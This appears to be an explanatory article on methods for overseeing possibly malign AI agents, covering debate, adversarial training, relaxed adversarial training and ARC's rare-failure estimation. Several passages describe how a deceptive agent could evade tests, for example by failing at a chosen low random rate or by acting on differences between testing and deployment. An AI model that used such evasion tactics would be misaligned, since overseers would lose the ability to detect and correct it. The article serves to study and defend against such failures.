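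1. Ask the system the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and about those from 4,001 to 8,000.
2. Reward the original answer if it is consistent with the other two. If both halves contain an odd number of primes, for example, the total must be even.
3. Pick one of the halves at random and test the answer for it in the same way.
4. Continue until only one number is left. The system says whether it is prime, and the overseer checks this by hand.

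A system that would pass every possible check must be right about everything. It is right about the single numbers, so it is right about the pairs, and so on up to the full range.

Suppose the system is right about every number except 1, which it takes to be prime. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, with 550 in the lower half and 457 in the upper half, so the correct answers are "odd" for the full range, "even" for the lower half and "odd" for the upper half. The system's mistake changes the first two to "even" and "odd". Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the answers are consistent and the system gets its reward. The same thing happens at every later step, because the system's count is off by one for every range that contains 1. Only the check on the number 1 fails, and the random halving reaches it about once in 8,000 tries.

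The complete tree has 15,999 questions. The system gets 14 of them wrong, an average error of 0.09%, but those 14 include the question the overseer wanted answered.

Christiano points out that even a system that is undecided about 1, and guesses afresh each time, will give about 8,000 wrong answers on average before the overseer corrects it. A bound on regret doesn't prevent this, because it counts only the mistakes that lower the reward. The overseer follows random paths through the tree of sub-questions, but everything important may happen in one small part of it. Christiano concluded that something has to direct the learner to the questions most likely to hold a surprise.

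### Errors in the worst places

Christiano concluded more broadly that a scheme for controlling AI systems should still work if a few errors occur wherever an adversary would put them. A bound on total error does not limit when the errors occur, and Christiano had no good candidate for an extra assumption that would rule out bad timing. A proof that allows for errors in the worst places would also cover flaws in the scheme that nobody has thought of.

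Some errors might really be adversarial. A model could do well in training in order to survive selection, then behave differently when the stakes are high. Christiano called this somewhat outlandish in 2016, but it is close to the malign failures that the control guarantee is supposed to exclude. He also accepted that some algorithms might fail this standard and still work in practice. The standard seems reasonable for judging whether an agent is malign, since training selects agents that get past the overseer.

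Christiano's next proposal replaced the random checks with a challenger. One system proposes an action, and a second system may challenge it. If it does, the two argue in front of a human judge. The challenger gains a point if it wins, loses one if it loses and scores zero if it stays silent. If its total score can never fall more than 20 points behind a good challenger's, 21 separate chances to challenge each proposal are enough to stop every bad one. The reasoning is the same as for the 1,001 repeated tests.

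The protection takes a lot of work, because the challenger has to consider each proposal 21 times. It also requires the limit on regret to stay small. Christiano noted that if regret grows as √T, as it does in general, the human ends up judging every decision. The challenger must also be able to convince the judge with an argument against any bad proposal, which later experiments with human debaters put in doubt.

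### Outvoting the mistakes

Splitting a task makes errors more likely, so Christiano proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a system that usually works into a group that fails less often. In his version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the group takes one of the most approved.

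For a yes-or-no question, the group can simply follow the majority. If each of three copies is right with probability r and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

R = 3r² − 2r³,

a formula that Lyons used for computers with three copies of each module. With r = 80%, R is 89.6%, so the error falls from 20% to 10.4%. With eleven copies it falls to about 1.2%.

Voting can more than make up for the errors that splitting adds, but only if the error rate per call is low. Suppose a task takes ten calls, all of which must be right, and the system takes a majority vote among three independent runs of the whole task. An error rate of 0.1% per call rises to about 1% for the task, and the vote cuts it to 0.03%. But an error rate of 1% per call rises to 9.6%, and the vote only cuts it to 2.6%, which is higher than the original 1%, so each round makes the system less reliable.

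These figures assume that the copies fail independently. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of three instances of one language model analysing the same patient's symptoms. If the symptoms mislead one instance, they may well mislead all three. The table compares three ways for a single copy to have an average error of 20%.

| Copies voting | 20% error on every question | 60% error on a quarter of questions, 6.7% on the rest | Always wrong on a fifth of questions |
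|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.2% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 18.8% | 20% |

Voting doesn't help when the copies are always wrong about the same questions. In the middle column, eleven copies do worse than three because voting favors the answer each copy is more likely to give. On questions where each copy is usually wrong, this makes the group wrong more often. With enough copies, the error in that column rises to 25%, higher than with one copy.

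Engineers who build safety-critical systems have the same difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability*, warn against assuming that redundant components fail independently. Redundancy may improve reliability on average, but engineers can't tell from this how reliable a particular system is. Littlewood and Rushby study a design with two components, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. One is complex and presumably has faults, while the other is simple enough, and analysed thoroughly enough, that engineers can plausibly claim it has none.

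Voting has another problem when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking among them at random. If the copies can't agree on which answers are good, the group can't tell the bad one from the others, and its error rate stays at 1%.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggests an alternative to voting for errors that coincide. He uses "attack" to mean an input that reliably makes a copy misbehave, such as a clever argument that persuades it to sabotage the group. If ten copies read the same argument, all ten will fail. The group can instead split the input so that no copy sees enough of it to be persuaded. This works if even the simplest attack is more complex than the pieces the group hands out.

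Christiano measures a query's complexity by how many queries someone would have to write at random, using any sensible method, before producing it. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Ten people could test about two million queries in a year, and he expected a little deliberate searching to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster. Splitting a task can remove some shared errors even as it gives independent errors more chances to occur. It also reduces ability somewhat. For example, a group will translate a French sentence less well if no member is allowed to read all of it.

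### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the primes example, the overseer would find the mistake at once if it knew where to look. Debate is supposed to solve this by giving an opponent a reason to look. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and described roughly how a debater makes such an argument:

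1. Start with the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any conclusion. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but not which step to challenge.

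The clearest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, almost every claim they check will be true.

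The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument with no visible mistake and two debaters who disagree about whether it has a hidden one.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. For example, a judge who checks 100 random steps of a 10,000-step argument has a 1% chance of finding a single flaw, even if that flaw makes the conclusion false. If the conclusion is false only when at least 1,000 steps are wrong, the judge has a more than 99.99% chance of finding a flaw when it is false.

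They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. In their honest arguments for physics questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict, which is probably too much to expect of a person. They could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. This is good evidence that the problem also arises outside cryptography, although the experiments used human debaters and a limited range of questions.

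Barnes also sees a reason for hope, because the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many steps. That is easy with prime factors but may often be hard in other subjects, and judges might learn to recognise when it is possible.

### Prover-estimator debate

A debater who can't find the flaw in an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each step is to contain it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) builds a form of debate around this idea. One model, the prover, makes a claim and argues for it. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

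1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward for agreeing with an answer drawn at random from that probability.
2. The prover breaks the question into q subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the question was too high, too low or about right. A random draw from the new probabilities settles which subclaims count as true, and so whether the answer counts as yes (1) or no (0). If the prover said "too low", it gains this result minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
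4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process for it. Later rounds carry larger rewards, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw.

A wrong argument might have ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, with neither model able to tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and reports that exactly one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. If it bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting "too high" also gains nothing on average. To win, the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, whereas the opponent in ordinary debate has to find the flaw in the argument.

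Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about a debate with d levels of subclaims, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument has sensitivity ρ, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power keeps the prover's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator's computing power grows.

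Wrong answers therefore reduce the prover's reward. If training finds the best strategy for a prover whose opponent adapts to it, and the prover has a suitable argument for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, then it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, but this requires suitable arguments for all but about 0.004% of the questions.

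### Stable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step where each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, regardless of how the errors overlap. The union bound gives ρ = q for any argument with q subclaims, so stability is useful when ρ is much smaller than q.

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. The claim fails if two of the eight are wrong. In the worst case, exactly two are always wrong, and the errors are spread evenly across the eight. Each study is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the claim is always wrong. The claim fails four times as often as each study, so ρ = 4. For a proof in which all twelve steps must be correct, ρ = 12. If the argument is three levels deep, the chance of error can grow by a factor of 4³ = 64 in the first case and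 12³ = 1,728 in the second. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in the same way.

The estimator's proven defence does not require stability. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. The protocol therefore avoids rewarding obfuscated arguments by also giving up on the delicate honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

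The definition of stability is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined it using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

An argument with many independent pieces of evidence tends to be more stable, but more pieces also raise the limit on the estimator's size, which contains a factor of 2^(3q). For the twelve studies, this factor is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A better construction might need a smaller estimator.

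The natural argument that an agent is benign is unstable. The claim "this agent never acts malignly" is true only if it is true for every group of inputs, so splitting the inputs into q groups gives ρ = q, and the protocol does no better than the union bound. To do better, a prover would need a different kind of argument, such as several independent lines of evidence about how the agent works, any one of which could be wrong without changing the verdict.

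Even with a stable argument, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the prover can still be wrong every time about a question with little weight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think an average-case analysis is necessary here, though they have not proved it. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so developers have to rely on training to find a good estimator. The guarantee also requires the human judgements in the last round to be right.

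### Learning what the judge wants

Most theories of debate assume that the models already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this leaves out training. They think even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of problems such as those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but can be hard to find. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. They conclude that a theory of oversight should be about learning, including what a system has learned about the distribution of cases it meets.

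This fits Christiano's plan well, since he never expected A to answer every possible subquestion. It is a good reason to study average performance on the subquestions that come up. But good average performance doesn't ensure a correct answer to a rare subquestion that decides the final answer, and a system that has learned the usual cases may be least reliable on such subquestions.

The theorems in the paper bound the total number of mistakes over any sequence of questions, without assuming a distribution. In each round, a proposer predicts an answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, so they must infer from the verdicts what kind of judge they have.

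One of the examples resembles the primes problem, because the feedback looks good while the answers are wrong. The proposer can use either of two arguments. If it uses the right one, the judge reaches the right verdict, but if it uses the wrong one, the judge accepts whatever the responder says. A responder that agrees with everything never exposes a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the wrong argument. The usual scoring of debaters by their worst-case losses doesn't discourage such a responder, because every responder always loses to an unbeatable proposer. Lechner and colleagues showed that, on average, the proposer then loses at most 1.5 debates but gives wrong answers in at least a quarter of all rounds. If the responder's score counts only the debates it could have won, the average number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5 in total.

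In another example, opposing debaters get half the answers wrong in the worst case even with the better scoring, but debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend more research on cooperative training. Developers use opposing debaters because they can't count on the models to cooperate, so cooperative training is less attractive for a possibly malign agent.

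A few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. For any number d, there is a learning problem in which cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except in k rounds, the total is about k + √(kd) + d, ignoring constants. If d = 100 and the feedback is wrong in 1,000 out of a million rounds (0.1%), that is about 1,400 mistakes (0.14%). With debate, the total can be around 100,000 (10%).

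## How can an overseer find failures that ordinary inputs do not show?

Even an overseer that grades every output correctly has checked the agent only on the inputs that have come up so far. The average here is over the inputs to one agent, not over agents or sub-questions.

### What a long clean record shows

Suppose an agent has handled m randomly drawn inputs without failing. The chance that it fails at least once on the next n depends on p, its unknown chance of failing on a random input. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the trials.

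1. For a given p, the chance that m trials are all clean is (1 − p)^m. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(m + 1).
2. In the same way, the chance that m + n trials are all clean is 1/(m + n + 1).
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next n trials are clean if the first m were: (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).
4. The chance of at least one failure in the next n trials is therefore n/(m + n + 1).

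After a million clean trials, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 trials, 50% in the next million, and 99% in the next 100 million. Clean trials are therefore good evidence only about short periods of use. Developers who can recover from one failure but not two face a much lower risk, because the chance of two or more failures in the next 10,000 trials is only about 0.01%.

The uniform prior is pessimistic about ordinary faults, since it assigns a 50% chance to failure rates above one half. But a malign agent might choose its failure rate to suit the tests. If it can't tell tests from real use, it can fail at random, at a rate low enough that its first failure may come after the tests. Hubinger calculated the best rate for such an agent. With a million trials and 10,000 later uses, it should fail on about one input in a million. It then has a 37% chance of passing the trials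 and, if it passes, a 1% chance of failing in use, so the chance of both is only about 0.4%. With 100 million later uses, it should fail on about one input in 22 million, and the chance of both rises to about 95%.

These figures hold only if the later inputs come from the same distribution as the trials. An agent that recognises some difference between testing and use can pass any number of tests and then fail. Developers can try to reproduce the difference in their tests, but some triggers are easier to recognise than to construct, so the agent may react to one that the overseer cannot produce.

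### Searching for a failing input

In 2018 Christiano described three ways to get good worst-case performance. The overseer can search for inputs on which the agent fails (adversarial training), prove that there are none (verification), or look inside the agent to understand when it would fail (transparency). Christiano thought all three were much more likely to work with an overseer significantly smarter than the agent, which amplification should provide.

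In adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make the agent fail, the overseer confirms the failures, and the developers train the agent on them. The overseer only has to recognise a malign action, so most of the difficulty is in the search. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, in which case a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more failures. The world is far more complex than any training process, so it would probably expose failures that the search missed.

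Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the adversary has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might manage this, but that it would be very hard to know that it had.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability with this method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to reject sentences with injuries. The system could keep generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

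Contractors then tried to write passages describing an injury that the classifier would miss. They could see its score as well as its verdict, so they knew when they were getting closer. The researchers also had GPT-3 rewrite known examples in many ways, and people checked the versions that got past the classifier. This produced training data faster, because checking a passage for injuries takes less time than inventing one. Another tool also helped the contractors search.

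Adversarial training about doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but they could still find one in less than an hour. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary inputs, and the researchers could set it to be very cautious without much loss in story quality.

In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to make failures far rarer, but adversarial training did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary inputs. The classifier became more resistant to the attacks it had trained on, but other kinds of attack probably still worked. Ziegler said the failure rate on ordinary inputs matters for a deceptive agent that fails at random, too rarely for anyone to notice in training. For a deceptive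 agent that might instead fail after a striking change in its situation, the time needed to find an attack is a rough guide to how it would behave.

Later researchers have given the adversary more freedom by letting it change the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, instead of its input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses this method, called latent adversarial training, as related work. By changing activations, the adversary can imitate the effect of an input that it can't write. It can also create internal states that no input would cause, so the model may learn to resist attacks that could never happen.

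### Proving that there is no failing input

A verifier tries to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. In principle it could check every input, but there are far too many. Christiano suggested shortening the proof by giving an imaginary adversary extra powers, including some that correspond to no real input. If the adversary still can't cause a failure, no real input can either.

For example, suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1, makes two copies of it, and outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0. A simple verifier that tracks only each number's range has to allow for the first copy being 1 and the second being 0, so it can prove only that the output is at most 1. That is enough if only outputs above 2 are dangerous, but if outputs above 0.5 are dangerous, the verifier can't certify the network even though it is safe. Verification is therefore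 more promising for properties that an agent satisfies by a wide margin. Christiano hopes to achieve such a margin by training agents to stay well away from malign actions.

The verifier also needs a specification, an exact definition of the behaviour to rule out, and nobody can write one for malign behaviour. Shah considered this a deal-breaker unless verification is combined with other methods. Christiano proposed using the overseer itself as the specification. If developers have a trusted model of the person H, they can combine copies of it into a trusted model of the first amplified overseer. They can then verify the next agent against that model and repeat the process for each later agent. The overseer can be slow, because nobody needs it once the agent is in use. Developers still need a way to get the first trusted model. Christiano suggested limiting it to a narrow range of questions,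 or replacing the person with a simple, explicit reasoning procedure.

Shah replied that this might work in theory but would be very resource-intensive, because most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification. Christiano didn't think speed mattered much, since the overseer would be only somewhat slower than the agent. Shah was more concerned that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano answered that if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task uses almost all of the model's capacity, verification might not add much to the resources needed for training. Neither of them had an example with a large model, so they were disagreeing about what future research would find.

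### Looking inside the agent

Transparency could reveal a failure before any input triggers it. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and remove everyone who refuses. From behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die if they refuse, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

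Christiano had a specific reason to think that malign failures are easier to find in this way than honest mistakes:

1. A malign failure uses the agent's intelligence against the overseer.
2. Gradient descent makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training.
3. The part responsible for a malign failure must therefore also run on training inputs, where other conditions keep it from causing harm.
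4. The overseer can look for it while the agent handles ordinary training data, without having to find the input that sets it off.

Shah first took this claim to mean that the agent would not generalise well beyond its training data, and was not confident of that. Christiano explained that the claim was only about where the intelligence comes from, and Shah found the argument clearer on rereading it. But Shah still saw transparency as extra safety, not a guarantee, because nobody can be sure that transparency tools show every possible failure in a form that people understand. Training against the tools makes this problem worse because it can select for failures that they don't show.

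A complete understanding of how a learned agent works still seems far off. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a current language model that solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate. People can measure that rate by running the model and counting its correct answers, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. Tools that give a partial understanding may still help an overseer decide where to look for failures, but the overseer can't conclude that an agent is safe just because the tools reveal no problems.

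### Describing an input that nobody can produce

Relaxed adversarial training combines search with transparency. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a class of inputs on which the agent fails, instead of requiring it to produce one. This description is called a pseudo-input. For example, nobody may be able to write a convincing message showing that the developers have lost control of the agent, but the overseer can still ask what the agent would do if it received one.

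The method is meant to rule out unacceptable behaviour. Christiano defines acceptable behaviour by two conditions. First, people can be happy with an agent that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful.

Hubinger turned the idea into a penalty that developers can use in training. Let M be the agent, and let α be a pseudo-input.

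1. Amplify(M) acts as the adversary and proposes an α for which it expects M to behave unacceptably.
2. Amplify(M) estimates P(α), the chance that an input of this kind will come up in use.
3. It also estimates the chance that M would behave unacceptably on such an input.
4. Training penalises M by the product, P(α) × P(unacceptable | α).

If one input in 100,000 matches the description α and M would behave unacceptably on 20% of those, the penalty is two in a million. The penalty can't be more than M's overall chance of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that chance if α covers every input on which M fails.

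Christiano's original version limited which descriptions the adversary could use. It allowed "an input that contains X" but not "an input that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because the second assumes the failure and no agent could do well on it. Hubinger's penalty makes this rule unnecessary because, if no realistic input would make M want to kill everyone, P(α) and the penalty are both practically zero. The overseer then has to estimate P(α) correctly, which is difficult.

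Hubinger listed four conditions for the oversight to succeed:

- When the overseer believes that the chance of unacceptable behaviour is below some small limit, it really is below that limit.
- If the chance is above the limit, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Training can find an agent that the overseer will confidently judge to be below the limit.

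The second and third conditions become easier to meet if the overseer distrusts whatever it can't understand. The adversary then only has to find a moderately plausible way for the agent to fail, and an opaque agent will always have one. This makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because a good agent also has to be transparent enough for the overseer to see that it is good. Hubinger considered that condition the most critical. If no competitive agent is that transparent, the method has little chance of working.

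Amplify(M) consists of calls to M, so if M is malign, its overseer may be malign too. This is one reason Hubinger wanted an earlier, trusted version as the overseer. To find where a problem began, the overseer can test the version saved halfway through training, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 10,000 saved versions, this takes about 14 checks. This search works only if the overseer can recognise the problem in each version it tests.

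The overseer also has to consider that an agent with no plan to deceive anyone now may form one if it gets more time to think or learns more about its situation. Hubinger therefore wanted tools that reveal an agent's objective, what it knows about the world, and how it would act in situations that nobody can set up. Some of this information might come from inspecting the finished model, and some from training it to be transparent or choosing a structure that is easier to interpret.

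Even partial success could be useful. If the overseer could find out how the agent believes training differs from use, developers might deploy the agent only where it can't tell the two apart. The formula for clean trials would then apply, at least to differences that the agent might exploit.

### Estimating the failure rate of an agent that has never failed

An overseer could also try to estimate how often the agent fails, without describing any particular failure. In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, this is the probability that a catastrophe detector C would flag the agent's output M(x), for an input x drawn from a distribution D:

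P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The distribution can consist of the inputs that a red team's method produces. Suppose each of the team's attempts has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. After a million attempts, the team will almost certainly have found nothing, but several billion similar attempts by users would probably cause at least one catastrophe. ARC wants to estimate the per-attempt probability from the structure of the agent and the detector.

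The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such an input by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three separate rates takes only about three million. This estimate can be badly wrong if the conditions are not independent. If all three always hold together, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

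One method for real networks works through the agent and the detector layer by layer:

1. Describe the distribution of inputs by the average of each number and by how the numbers vary together.
2. Calculate the same quantities for the activations after the next layer, and treat those activations as if they followed a normal distribution.
3. Repeat this up to the detector's final output, and read off the probability of an alarm.

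The calculation does not run inputs through the network, so its estimate can reflect events that would never appear in a sample. However, it can miss how different numbers are related. ARC describes a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. If the function is too complicated for the method to analyze, the method treats the results as two separate coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time. The simple verifier has the same weakness, but it errs on the side of caution, while this estimate can err in either direction.

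Estimating the failure rate accurately is also infeasible in general, because the problem is NP-hard. ARC argues that the overseer doesn't need much accuracy. Catastrophic actions are usually complex, so a benign agent would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive agent takes them on purpose and will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested. Its failure rate may be tiny but still many times higher than a benign agent's. This is a good argument for tolerating large errors, but the overseer could not tell the two agents apart if both estimates were zero.

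Wu and Hilton compared four methods on a simple version of the problem. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, generated random inputs in eight ways, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next word or word fragment. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about four billion inputs. They tested the methods on rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

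Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If inputs that produce the output become 1,000 times more common, each one counts for a thousandth. The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate to rare values. One of these splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 recordings give a million artificial ones. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

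That result is less encouraging for failures that are very hard to find, because importance sampling has to find examples of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search often produced no examples of the rarest outputs, so the estimate fell to zero. In the original comparison, Wu and Hilton had corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know for a real agent.

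Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The method does not need to find an input that produces the output, but it depends on a rough model of which activations are likely, and that model caused some large underestimates.

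When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate. An overseer looking for catastrophes would probably prefer the method that overestimates, as long as its estimates don't lead the overseer to reject every useful agent.

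*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole answers from a language model, to estimate how often the model answers one particular query harmfully. The researchers make unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers more often, sample from those, and then correct for the difference. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. This helps with queries that people already know to test, but the method samples only the model's answers, so it doesn't reveal which other queries are dangerous.

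### From random networks to trained ones

Since 2025 ARC has worked mainly on the theory of simpler networks. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that estimates based on a network's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator can use a short explanation of the network's structure, but it cannot assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs and nothing in its structure explains why, the estimator must treat these as 100 separate facts. ARC hopes that a method which never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

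Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for MLPs with random weights. An MLP is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Their method estimates the average output over random inputs by extending the layer-by-layer calculation to more complicated relationships between activations, such as those among three or four units. They proved that for very wide networks of fixed depth, it can reach a given small error with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs, where n is the number of units in each layer.

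In tests with 256 units per layer, the most efficient versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using the same computation as 5,695 samples, which would almost always contain no example of such an event.

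The theorem is an average over random weights, so it has the limitation that Dai pointed out in Christiano's guarantee. It shows that the method does well on most random networks, but a trained network is not random. ARC illustrates the difference with logical formulas. Suppose a formula has 100 conditions, and a random assignment of true and false to its variables meets each condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. That is a reasonable estimate for a formula picked at random, but it could be far too low for one chosen because many assignments satisfy it. Training selects a network's weights in a similar way.

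Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This is possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as the network learns. If researchers can solve this problem, training on such estimates could make a catastrophe less likely even if it never appears in the samples, whereas ordinary training can't respond to it.

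For trained networks, ARC plans to watch the training, record structure as it forms, and use that record to improve the estimate. The finished weights alone may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that someone can disguise a program so well that no efficient inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. ARC also needs a way to handle inputs from real users, which don't follow a neat mathematical distribution.

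In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He sees the plan as a promising backup in case other methods fail, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

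An accurate estimate would still depend on the distribution D and the detector C. D may give no weight to an opportunity that the agent expects but the red team can't foresee or reproduce. C's mistakes matter less if it still detects some attempts of every kind. Suppose an agent attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million and C detects one attempt in 1,000. The true alarm rate is then one in a billion, which a good enough estimator could still distinguish from a benign agent's much lower rate. If the agent knows of a kind of catastrophe that C never detects, the alarm rate is zero, and even a perfect estimate will make the agent look safe.

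## Can a guarantee hold for every single answer or agent?

An estimated failure rate is an average over inputs. For some mathematical problems, a short procedure can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on every input. Other methods let a user check a single answer without trusting the system that gave it. Both approaches can rule out blind spots, but only for problems with a suitable structure and an exact definition of a correct answer.

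### Correcting a program with its own answers

In 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described self-correction. Its simplest use is for linear functions, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose a program P for such a function is wrong on at most 1/8 of its inputs. To find f(x) for a particular x:

1. Choose r at random from all possible inputs.
2. Run P on x + r and on r.
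3. Subtract the second output from the first. If both are right, the difference is f(x).
4. Repeat with new random choices of r, and take the most common result.

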